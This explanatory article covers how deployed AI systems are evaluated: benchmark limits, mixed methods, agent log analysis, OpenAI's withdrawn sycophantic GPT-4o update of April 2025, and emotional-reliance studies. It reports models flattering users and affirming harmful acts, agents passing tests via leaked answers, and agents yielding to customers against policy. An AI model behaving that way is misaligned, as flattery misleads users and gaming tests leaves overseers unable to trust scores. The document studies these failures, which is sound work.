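# Evaluating AI systems in use by combining observation, records and measurement

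## Why one score does not describe an AI system in use

An AI system in use, or deployed system, is a trained model together with the instructions, tools, filters, interface and users around it. Examples include ChatGPT, a driverless taxi and a program that answers an airline's customers. Companies, regulators and researchers evaluate these systems to learn what they do, how well they do it and how they affect the people who rely on them.

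Most published results come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It is a form of offline evaluation, which means any test of a model before or apart from real use. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and can test many models on the same tasks. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's immediate outputs, which benchmarks measure, from what follows over time once people use the system at work or at home. Whether an assistant improves anybody's work is a question about these later effects, which depend on many parts of the system besides the model.

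### The layers of a deployed system

The bottom layer of the airline's assistant is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model continues a text. Benchmarks come closer to measuring this layer than any other, but they only sample it. A model's answers vary between runs, and a single score does not show how much. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

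The instructions are the layer above the weights. They are a text that the airline places ahead of every conversation, covering the refund policy, the tone and the subjects to avoid. A benchmark replaces this text with its own instructions. When Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, they told the models on some tests to respond only with a number so that a program could score the reply, which is an instruction no airline would give its assistant.

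Filters are separate programs that screen what the customer types or what the model writes, and block some of it. An evaluator who connects directly to the model may bypass them and so count answers that no customer would see. Retrieval software searches the airline's own documents and pastes passages into the model's input. If the fare table is out of date, even an excellent model will give a wrong price, and a benchmark that supplies its own documents cannot detect that error.

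Tools let the model act, for example by looking up a booking, moving a passenger to another flight or issuing a refund. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which tool errors accounted for half or more of all failed tasks, and others in which adding a missing tool raised performance by over 10%. Engineers call the software that sets a model's instructions, memory, tools and effort its harness (some papers say "scaffold"). The same model weights can get quite different scores in different harnesses.

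Many products also contain more than one model. Routing software sends each message to one of them, perhaps a cheap model for a question about baggage rules and an expensive one for a missed connection. A published score for the expensive model applies only to the messages it receives.

The interface is what the customer sees or hears, such as a text box or a voice, a record of earlier messages, and a button to reach a human. Most benchmarks for generative AI pose one question and score one answer. Desai and colleagues left out every benchmark that needed more than one turn because longer exchanges required too much computing. But customers are also part of the system, and they ask again, misremember booking numbers, lose patience, and follow bad advice or ignore good advice. Schwartz and colleagues say the biggest weakness of benchmarks is arguably that they fail to account for how people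 and AI depend on each other. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Their review covers papers only through 2024, so it misses the newer benchmarks that test agents on long jobs.

Some evaluators have begun to study the user layer directly. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) describes FRAME, a programme based at Virginia State University that aims to record where AI fits into people's work, when and why they stop using it, and what happens next, including rework, delay and burdens shifted to others.

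### Constructs and validity

Even a test of the whole system, users included, can measure the wrong thing. A construct is the property a test is meant to measure, as distinct from the score. Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about that property.

Suppose a company wants its assistant to be helpful, meaning that people leave a conversation better able to do what they set out to do. It cannot observe that directly, so it asks users to rate each answer and calls the average rating "helpfulness". A new version praises users more and contradicts them less, and the average rises. Users may still be no better able to reach their goals than before.

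There is good evidence that flattery alone would raise a rating of this kind. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with, flatter or validate users to excess. Across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In the paper's 2025 preprint, participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9% higher than that of non-sycophantic ones, both when they judged hypothetical cases and when they talked to the system live. Yet a single conversation with a sycophantic system also made participants less willing to take responsibility for their part in a dispute. A company's rating could therefore rise while some of its users end up worse off.

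A standard check in psychology is whether two measures of the same construct agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with measures of something else (discriminant validity). Desai and colleagues adapted this check to benchmarks. They grouped benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, ranked their 53 models on every benchmark, and computed how closely each pair of rankings matched. Rankings from safety benchmarks that shared a concept often matched only weakly. BBQ-accuracy, a test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks did, and it is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. In some cases, sharing a test format, such as multiple choice, made two rankings more alike than sharing a concept did.

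A weak match does not prove that a benchmark is bad, because two teams may mean different and equally defensible things by "bias", as Desai and colleagues point out. But in that case, a buyer can't learn much about what a benchmark measures from the label "bias".

### Three kinds of evidence

Evaluators who want more than a score can draw on qualitative observation, on records and on quantitative measures.

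In qualitative observation, people watch, interview or read closely to describe what happens and why. It is the best way to find a problem that nobody had thought to count. It requires access either to people who will sit with a researcher or to the conversations themselves. It misleads because the cases are few, the volunteers are unusual, people behave differently in front of an observer, and the observer may notice mainly what they expected to see.

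Records are traces that somebody keeps for a purpose other than evaluation: crash reports, complaints, release notes, session files, court filings. They show what happened, and when, while nobody was running a study. Access depends on who holds them. Anyone may read a public court filing, but a company controls access to the complaints it receives. A record's purpose also determines what goes into it, which is usually why records mislead. Complaint records leave out customers who left without complaining, and a count of complaints means little without a count of conversations. Data that a company gathers to satisfy a regulator have the same weakness. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which uses automated driving as its example, proposes asking which claim any measurement supports, under which conditions and with what assumptions.

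Quantitative measures are counts, tests, surveys and experiments. They show how often something happens, how much of it there is and, in experiments, whether the AI made the difference. They require very different levels of access. Anyone can run a benchmark on a model that is on sale. Counting what happens in real conversations requires the usage log, which stores a system's conversations or actions with its real users and which normally only the company has. An A/B test requires control of the product because it gives randomly chosen users a new version and compares them with users of the old one. A randomised trial randomly selects who or what gets the AI, and outside researchers can run one if they can recruit the participants.

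A score misleads when it no longer measures what it was meant to measure, as happened with the helpfulness rating, or when people draw causal conclusions from it that the study design cannot support. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) states that benchmarks assess outputs without randomising any people, that red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) does not represent ordinary users, and that observational studies cannot support causal claims. Many economists would find the last claim too strict, since accidents of timing or geography can sometimes substitute for random assignment, but it seems about right as a default for company dashboards.

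The boundaries between observation, records and measurement are loose. A usage log is a record, but reading fifty of its conversations closely is qualitative observation, and using an AI grader (a language model that labels or scores another system's outputs) to sort a million of them is measurement.

### Where the idea of combining methods comes from

Social scientists faced the same difficulty long before language models. Denzin (2015), in *Triangulation*, traces the practice of combining methods in their field to a 1959 paper by Campbell and Fiske, which is also the source of Desai and colleagues' approach. In 1966 Webb, Campbell, Schwartz and Sechrest published *Unobtrusive Measures*, about evidence that researchers can collect without people's cooperation and without changing their behaviour. Questionnaires and interviews dominated social research at the time, and Webb and colleagues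 lamented "this overdependence upon a single, fallible method". Hill, White and Wallace (2014), in *Unobtrusive measurement of psychological constructs in organizational research*, explain that people who do not know they are being measured cannot adjust their answers, and that archives let researchers study earlier periods. Complaints and crash reports have the same advantages for evaluating AI.

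Webb and colleagues also used the word "triangulation", a surveyor's term, for studying one question by several means. Bryman's *Triangulation* quotes their claim that confirmation by two or more independent measurement processes greatly reduces uncertainty about what a finding means. The claim depends on the processes being independent. Bryman warns that two sets of data may agree and both be flawed, so triangulation is worth the effort when the methods have different errors. Two AI graders built on the same model, for instance, may both favor flattering answers, and their agreement would then add almost no evidence.

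In 1970 Denzin widened the term "triangulation" to four forms: combining data from different times, places and people; several investigators; several theories; and several methods. He later doubted that the aim should be confirmation. In his 2015 account, each method shows a different part of reality, the parts do not form a coherent picture, and researchers combine them for depth. Both views are useful for evaluating AI systems. Whether wrong refunds rose in June is a factual question, and a method can give the wrong answer. What customers want from an assistant is less settled, and an interview and a group discussion may produce different answers because people speak differently in private and in company.

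Agreement is anyway only one reason to combine methods. Greene, Caracelli and Graham (1989), in *Toward a Conceptual Framework for Mixed-Method Evaluation Designs*, examined 57 evaluations of educational and social programmes and arrived at five purposes, which researchers still use. Schoonenboom and Johnson (2017), in *How to Construct a Mixed Methods Research Design*, reprint the definitions. Applied to the airline, they look like this:

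| Purpose | What the second method is for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Triangulation | Checking whether results agree | Compare the wrong refunds in the accounts with those that readers find in a sample of conversations |
| Complementarity | Elaborating or clarifying a result | Interview customers who gave low ratings |
| Development | Helping to build the other method | Write survey questions from what the interviews turned up |
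| Initiation | Looking for contradiction and new questions | Ask why complaints and ratings are both rising |
| Expansion | Covering more ground | Time the conversations, and separately observe the staff who take over the hard cases |

Greene and colleagues found that evaluators often claimed triangulation when their study design could not support it, and that relatively few combined the different kinds of data in their analysis. Evaluators still make such claims. *Extending the UXR Point of View Playbook* (2026) describes research on the coding agent in Gemini Code Assist. The team held walkthroughs and interviews with 32 people and learned that users wanted a collaborator whose work they could check and correct, whereas the company's leadership had imagined users handing over a task and coming back hours later. A survey of 134 developers then quantified the findings from the sessions, and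 the product changed direction. The paper calls this triangulation. In Greene and colleagues' 1989 terms, it is mostly development, because the survey took its subject matter from the sessions and could not easily have contradicted them.

That study is an example of the exploratory sequential design, in which exploration comes before measurement. It is one of the three basic designs in *Practical Guide to Achieve Rigor and Data Integration in Mixed Methods Research*. The explanatory sequential design starts with numbers and then explains them, as when an evaluator notices that nearly every model fails the same task and reads the transcripts to see why. In the convergent design, the two happen at the same time, as when the airline surveys its customers in the same week that analysts read a sample of conversations, and then compares the results. Schoonenboom and Johnson add that timing and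 dependence are separate. Two studies can take place in the same week and still be dependent if the results of one guide the analysis of the other.

### Judging agents from their logs

The case for a second kind of evidence is strongest for agents, which are systems that plan and take many steps towards a goal. An agent may take thousands of actions, such as searching the web, running code and editing files, but most benchmarks record only whether it passed or failed. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators must also analyse the log, the stored record of what the agent received, did and produced.

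They argue that the inference from a score to a decision to deploy can fail in three ways. First, the score may misstate capability. Agents have passed security tests by finding the answers in blog posts, and have failed other tests because the scoring code had a bug. Second, a real capability may not carry over to actual work. By one estimate they cite, maintainers of software projects would reject half the solutions that pass a well-known coding benchmark. Third, a capable agent may do damage that the score doesn't reflect. An agent that fails through a small syntax error and one that fails by deleting a branch of the code both receive zero.

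They tested the argument on τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated airline customer, consults a database and must follow a written policy. The usual score, pass^5, estimates the chance that an agent succeeds at a task five times out of five. If the agent ran task *i* *n* times and succeeded *c* times, the task's score is C(*c*,5)/C(*n*,5), the share of possible sets of five runs that contain only successes. The overall score is the average over tasks. This standard is severe, since an agent that succeeds four times in five will succeed five times in a row only about a third of the time.

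Kirgis and colleagues searched the results of 13 models for tasks that almost no agent passed, or that the more capable agents failed more often, which is a strange pattern if the task is sound. They gave AI graders the full instructions, the log, the agent's submission and the official answer, asked whether the submission deserved to pass, and then checked the questions by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 were faulty. Nine had official answers that conflicted with the policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing those tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

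The size of that jump needs careful interpretation. The two averages imply that agents had scored under 2% on the faulty half, so removing it was bound to roughly double the result. The search also targeted tasks that were graded too harshly, and would have been less likely to catch tasks that let bad work through. Still, another team had already reported many of the same faults, and Kirgis and colleagues learned of this only after finishing their own analysis, which makes the overlap a strong example of triangulation by investigator.

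The logs also showed a difference between agents with similar scores that would matter to an airline. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer was instructed to press for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both since superseded, had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often.

Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections to log analysis. They argue that better benchmarks would not make it unnecessary, because no designer can foresee every shortcut an agent will find, and the record so far supports them. They also reject the view that a success counts the same however the agent achieved it, because a benchmark exists to predict behaviour elsewhere, and a lucky shortcut may fail if the surroundings change slightly. The hardest objection is that reading long logs at scale takes language models, whose own scoring can be unreliable.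 Kirgis and colleagues think that spotting a specified behaviour in a text is much easier than acting well over thousands of steps, and they want humans to check the labels on logs that were not used to write the grading instructions. That is reasonable, but it makes the method only as good as the checking. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) offer a procedure with worked code in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, and note that the field still lacks a standard one.

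Kirgis and colleagues define log analysis as the study of benchmark runs, where the customer is simulated. The equivalent for a deployed system is the usage log, which records real customers and which few outsiders ever see.

### What can change between two observations

All of this becomes harder when an evaluator repeats the evaluation later, because the system, its users or the measuring instrument may have changed. The provider may have retrained the model, rewritten the instructions or altered the routing, with or without an announcement. New users may have arrived, and existing ones may have learned what the assistant can do and how persistently to ask for a refund. The evaluation may use a new AI grader, a reworded survey question or a different rule about which incidents to report. The correction to τ-Bench Airline, for example, doubled the average score although the agents had not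 changed.

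## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. The update had done well in automated tests and in an experiment with real users, but some employees who tried it by hand had been uneasy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, is a rare public account by an AI company of the evidence it had before a launch and how it misread that evidence.

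The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced improvements in "both intelligence and personality". Complaints about unearned praise started at once. In one case, a user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

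By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it rewrote ChatGPT's instructions, which was the fastest change it could make. Interconnects (2025), a newsletter on AI research, pointed out that new instructions could only reduce the problem, because the update had also altered the model's weights. On Monday OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

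### What each check showed

OpenAI had examined the update in four ways before launching it.

| Check | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Expert testing ("vibe checks") | How the model came across to experienced staff who spent a long time talking to it | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
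| Safety evaluations | Mainly whether the model would help a malicious user, plus its answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No obstacle to launch |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but OpenAI had designed them mostly around people who want to do harm, rather than people who ask for advice and get too much agreement. OpenAI also tested for some other misbehaviour, such as deception and made-up facts, but used those results mainly to track progress.

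The A/B test also helped to choose the update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers had made many versions of it with slightly different training recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They gave these to some users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the team that ran ChatGPT treated the rate at which people returned as an important measure of success.

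### Why the numbers looked good

No evaluation in OpenAI's launch process measured sycophancy, so the update's good results in mathematics, coding and general chat were almost no evidence of whether it flattered people. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

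The A/B test did not fill this gap, even though real users were asking the model about their own lives, because it measured their approval, which OpenAI had also used to train the model. In reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals represent correctness or safety, and others represent whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes its combined changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

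OpenAI has not published how much weight each signal had, but invented numbers show how such a shift can work. Suppose a user describes a reckless plan, and the model can give either a frank or a flattering answer. The primary signal gives the frank answer 8 points and the flattering answer 5. The thumbs signal gives them 5 and 9. If the thumbs signal has a share *w* of the total reward, the frank answer scores 8 − 3*w* and the flattering answer scores 5 + 4*w*. The frank answer scores higher as long as *w* is below 3/7, or about 43%. Above that share, training pushes the model towards flattery. An A/B test that counts thumbs will then compare 9 with 5 and show a clear improvement.

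The A/B test may have been sound as an experiment, but it shared an error with the training signal, because both counted an answer as good when the user was pleased with it. A larger sample would only have made OpenAI more confident that people liked the new version. Interconnects adds that sycophancy is likely whenever the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply. Someone who has just described a quarrel with a sister has a stake in the answer that a hired rater would not have.

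The way OpenAI assembles updates may have made things worse. It tests many small adjustments separately, then combines them into one model. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, to ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and to the freshness of its data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. In the example above, if three changes each raised the share of the thumbs signal by 15 percentage points, starting from zero, the frank answer would still win after one or two changes but lose after all three. OpenAI evaluated the combined model, but its tests did not measure flattery.

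OpenAI was tentative about whether the thumbs signal was to blame. It called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that the changes "may have played a part". It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The employees who spoke to the Times said more bluntly that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither account describes the obvious experiment of training the same update without the new signal and comparing the two.

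User approval was also already part of OpenAI's training. The company's first statement on the episode mentions thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models, although Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that it appeared to be using thumbs data in this way for the first time, after collecting it for years. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes millions of head-to-head comparisons by ChatGPT users that went into training updates to GPT-4o. The new signal probably strengthened a tendency the model already had.

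Events after the withdrawal fit that reading. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the personality too sycophantic, as Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports. One of those updates was the version OpenAI restored, a late-March release known internally as GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. An A/B test is badly suited to catching this kind of drift, because it compares a new version only with its predecessor. If each release flatters slightly more than the last, and users like each slightly better, every test will show an improvement.

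### Whether people prefer flattery

OpenAI's explanation depends on people rewarding flattery when they rate answers. The best test of that assumption is *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues published in Science in March 2026. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, on 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements describing harmful acts such as faking a supervisor's signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged that the poster behaved badly in all 2,000 cases. An AI grader then counted the models' replies that explicitly affirmed the user's action.

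Human respondents affirmed the action in 39% of the requests for advice, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The models affirmed the action in 51% of the Reddit posts, where the human baseline was zero, and in 47% of the harmful statements. The study's headline figure of 49% makes most sense as a gap in percentage points between AI and humans, because no rate can be 49% higher than zero. If the 48% is also in percentage points, the models affirmed the action in 87% of the requests for advice.

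Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return to the same adviser. Those two outcomes closely resemble preference and daily return, the measures on which HH had won.

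After the live chats, participants who had talked to the sycophantic model also felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received non-sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. Many described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair", so a company that asked its users whether the chatbot flattered them would probably learn little.

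These experiments compared approval with disapproval, without a neutral condition, so the contrast was surely sharper than between two successive versions of GPT-4o. The researchers asked participants whether they would return, whereas OpenAI could see who actually did. They also did not compare the April update with the version before it. Still, with different participants, prompts and study design, they found that higher ratings can accompany worse advice, which makes OpenAI's account of its A/B test much more credible.

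### The decision to launch

Although a few testers had misgivings about the update, it had done well on every metric, and OpenAI decided to launch it.

There was a reasonable case for doing so. According to OpenAI, the testers' complaint was vague, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style than about sycophancy. A small group of specialists also had a different impression from the people the product is built for. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. If they felt that way about most of them, their unease was weak evidence. In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post on Columbia University's statistical modelling blog, Jessica warns that hindsight makes the problem look easier to foresee than it was. She also doubts that experts' judgements of a model's personality are stable over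 time or indicate much about how risky an update is.

But the A/B result did not contradict the testers. Users would have liked the update whether it was better or merely more flattering, so their approval was no reason to set aside the testers' concern. OpenAI treated the two results as evidence on the same question when they were evidence on different ones. Before choosing, staff could also have compared a few hundred answers from the old and new versions side by side and counted the unearned compliments. That would have taken a little longer, but it would have measured what the testers had only felt.

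How badly OpenAI erred depends on what the testers said, and the accounts differ. OpenAI wrote that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" but that nobody had explicitly flagged it in hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal tests. If the testers had only a vague feeling, OpenAI's mistake was failing to find out what caused it. If they had named the fault, the company launched despite a specific warning that it had no measurements to rebut, which is much harder to defend. The newspaper's account seems likelier, since several insiders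 support it and OpenAI had an interest in how the story was told.

OpenAI concluded that launching had been "the wrong call" and that the testers had noticed a blind spot in its other measures. Willison likewise considers the company's biggest mistake to be letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. The case suggests that, before launching, a company should investigate objections its metrics cannot address. It does not show that testers should have a veto. The episode is famous because the testers were right, and companies do not publish post-mortems of launches where staff concerns proved unfounded.

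### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including unreliability, deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence alone if necessary, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, to consider an early testing phase for volunteers, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

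The new measurements are the easiest part to verify. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the next default model in August 2025, reports that the company scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the new default model 0.052. OpenAI also sampled answers at random from early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. The company was now using A/B tests to measure sycophancy as well as user satisfaction.

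OpenAI trained the model against one sycophancy score and then judged it by another, and the card does not explain how independent the two scores are. If the same kind of grader produced both, the model may have learned to avoid the flattery that the grader recognises and kept subtler forms. Using live traffic addresses the concern that the test messages were unrepresentative, but the grader could still miss those subtler forms. By contrast, outside researchers who later audited GPT-4o and GPT-5 in conversations about delusions used their own tests. The card also gives no score for the withdrawn April update, which would have helped show whether the new evaluation could have caught it.

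Some users found GPT-5 cold, and within weeks OpenAI made it warmer by adding phrases such as "Good question". The company said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objected that OpenAI had not explained how praising a user's question differs from sycophancy. The objection is fair, because readers cannot interpret the test results without knowing which compliments count as sycophantic.

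There is less evidence about how OpenAI now uses approval. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it gave no details. It remained under commercial pressure. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Many people also still preferred GPT-4o. When OpenAI tried to retire it in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers. OpenAI did not permanently retire the model until 13 February 2026. The Decoder reports that OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that GPT-4o's potential for harm was difficult to contain.

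OpenAI continued to find faults that its launch tests had not covered. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced evaluations of emotional reliance and of replies to people showing signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. OpenAI ran them retrospectively on the default model of 15 August, which complied with OpenAI's policies in 51% and 27% of cases respectively. An updated version released on 3 October reached 98% and 93%. The improvement is partly due to the method, because OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. But the August model scored low even though it had launched with much better sycophancy results than GPT-4o.

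By 2026 OpenAI was publishing more about small updates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the ChatGPT models released on 6 August, lists separate scores for the May and June updates of the previous default model. It includes tests for mental health and emotional reliance but has no section on sycophancy, so readers cannot use it to see how the 2025 sycophancy figures have changed.

The same card describes another conflict between kinds of evidence, in which the offline result was the worrying one. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, where an AI played a difficult user, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% for the June update to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the new model for subscribers. Experiments with real users showed no increase in undesirable replies. This online evidence was better than in April 2025 because OpenAI had looked for harmful replies directly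 rather than relying on whether people liked the model. But conversations about self-harm are a small part of ordinary traffic, so an experiment can easily miss a change in them. OpenAI launched the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two results differed.

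## Emotional reliance on ChatGPT, studied through logs, a survey and a trial

Shortly before OpenAI released the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users, some of the company's researchers published work on whether people were becoming emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. OpenAI uses "emotional reliance" to mean an attachment to the model that comes at the expense of someone's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a poor guide to this reliance, and any harm would build up over weeks, mostly away from the screen.

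Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, studied emotional reliance on ChatGPT through its usage logs, a survey of its users and a randomised trial. OpenAI analysed the logs itself and ran the trial with the MIT Media Lab, whose researchers led a fuller paper on the trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025). Much of the work concerns Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk with a model that takes in and produces speech. Phang and colleagues expected speech to lead to more emotional use than typing.

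### Counting emotional conversations without reading them

In the main log analysis, AI graders labelled more than 3 million conversations without anyone on the project reading them. The researchers kept only the labels, which they linked to internal user numbers to follow the same people over time.

Each grader answered yes, no or unsure to one question, such as whether the assistant had called the user by a pet name like "honey". Phang and colleagues wrote 25 such questions. Five were broad and covered loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence. The other 20 covered specific signs, such as a user seeking support or attributing human qualities to ChatGPT. The software ran a specific question only when a related broad one had produced a yes, and otherwise recorded a no. Most conversations contain little emotion, so this saved a lot of computing, with about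 36 million labels in total, or about 12 per conversation.

The shortcut can miss real cases, because a specific grader never receives a conversation that the broad ones miss. If each stage catches 90% of the real cases it receives, the two together catch only 81%. To protect privacy, the researchers could not open a flagged conversation to check whether the user was lonely or was writing a short story about a lonely man. They checked each grader against a small set of internal examples, analysed only English conversations, and treated the labels as a description of broad patterns rather than a precise reading of any one conversation.

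The researchers compared heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode with a random sample of everyone who used that mode. Heavy users were people who, on at least one day, ranked among the top 1,000 for messages sent in it. Heavy users triggered every grader more often than the random sample did, and some graders more than twice as often.

The differences among the heavy users were more striking. Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 of them for three months and sorted them by how often they triggered each grader. Most of these people almost never triggered most of the graders, often doing so in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. An average across ChatGPT's users, or even its heaviest users, would hide these people almost completely.

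The researchers also used the logs for a first look at change over time. For each person with at least 14 days of use, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of flagged conversations. Most lines were flat or sloped down, but a small group's rose. Some of the decline may be an artefact, since people entered the sample on an unusually busy day and may have then returned to normal. Where the line rose, the researchers cannot use the logs to separate the influence of ChatGPT from that of a divorce or a new job, because the logs contain nothing systematic about a user's life outside the chat.

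### Asking the users

To find out how people saw their relationship with ChatGPT, OpenAI showed both groups a pop-up survey with 11 multiple-choice questions in mid-November 2024. It received 4,076 replies, 1,743 of them from heavy users. The two groups gave similar answers, though heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, to find talking to it more comfortable than talking to people face to face, and to be upset by a change in its voice or personality. Only a minority in either group thought of it as a friend or preferred it to people.

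It is odd that groups with such different conversations described themselves so similarly. One reason may be the mix of people who replied. People chose whether to answer, and the pop-up appeared only on ChatGPT's website, although Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones. Somebody who talked to ChatGPT for hours on a phone and never opened the website could not have taken part. People also may not see themselves as their conversations suggest, which was one of the researchers' reasons for pairing the survey with the logs.

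About 400 survey respondents held most of their conversations in English, so the researchers could compare their answers with the labels the graders gave their conversations. Respondents who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend triggered the broad graders more often, along with specific ones such as those for seeking support and expressing affection. This is some evidence of convergent validity, but it does not show how many of the labels were wrong.

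### The 28-day trial

The trial used paid volunteers because OpenAI decided not to experiment on its ordinary users' wellbeing without their consent. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, gave them ChatGPT accounts running GPT-4o, and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Only 981 finished, and each received $100.

The trial randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three modes with three kinds of task. The modes were text, a professional and rather distant voice, and a warmer, more expressive voice. Some people received a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for. Others received an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped technology, and the rest talked about whatever they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, contact with friends and family from 0 to 5, and both emotional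 dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it from 1 to 5. Dependence and problematic use were first measured at the end of the first week, so the trial could not detect changes in them during the first few days.

Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Neither change is strong evidence of ChatGPT's effect, because everyone in the trial was using it. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both.

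The trial was better suited to comparing the modes and the tasks. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that people in both voice groups ended up less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. The differences were very small, with loneliness coefficients of −0.04 for the distant voice and −0.03 for the warm one. These are probably points on the questionnaire's scale, in which case they amount to about a twentieth of the standard deviation among participants at the start. People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier (0.03) but less dependent (−0.06) than those who conversed freely.

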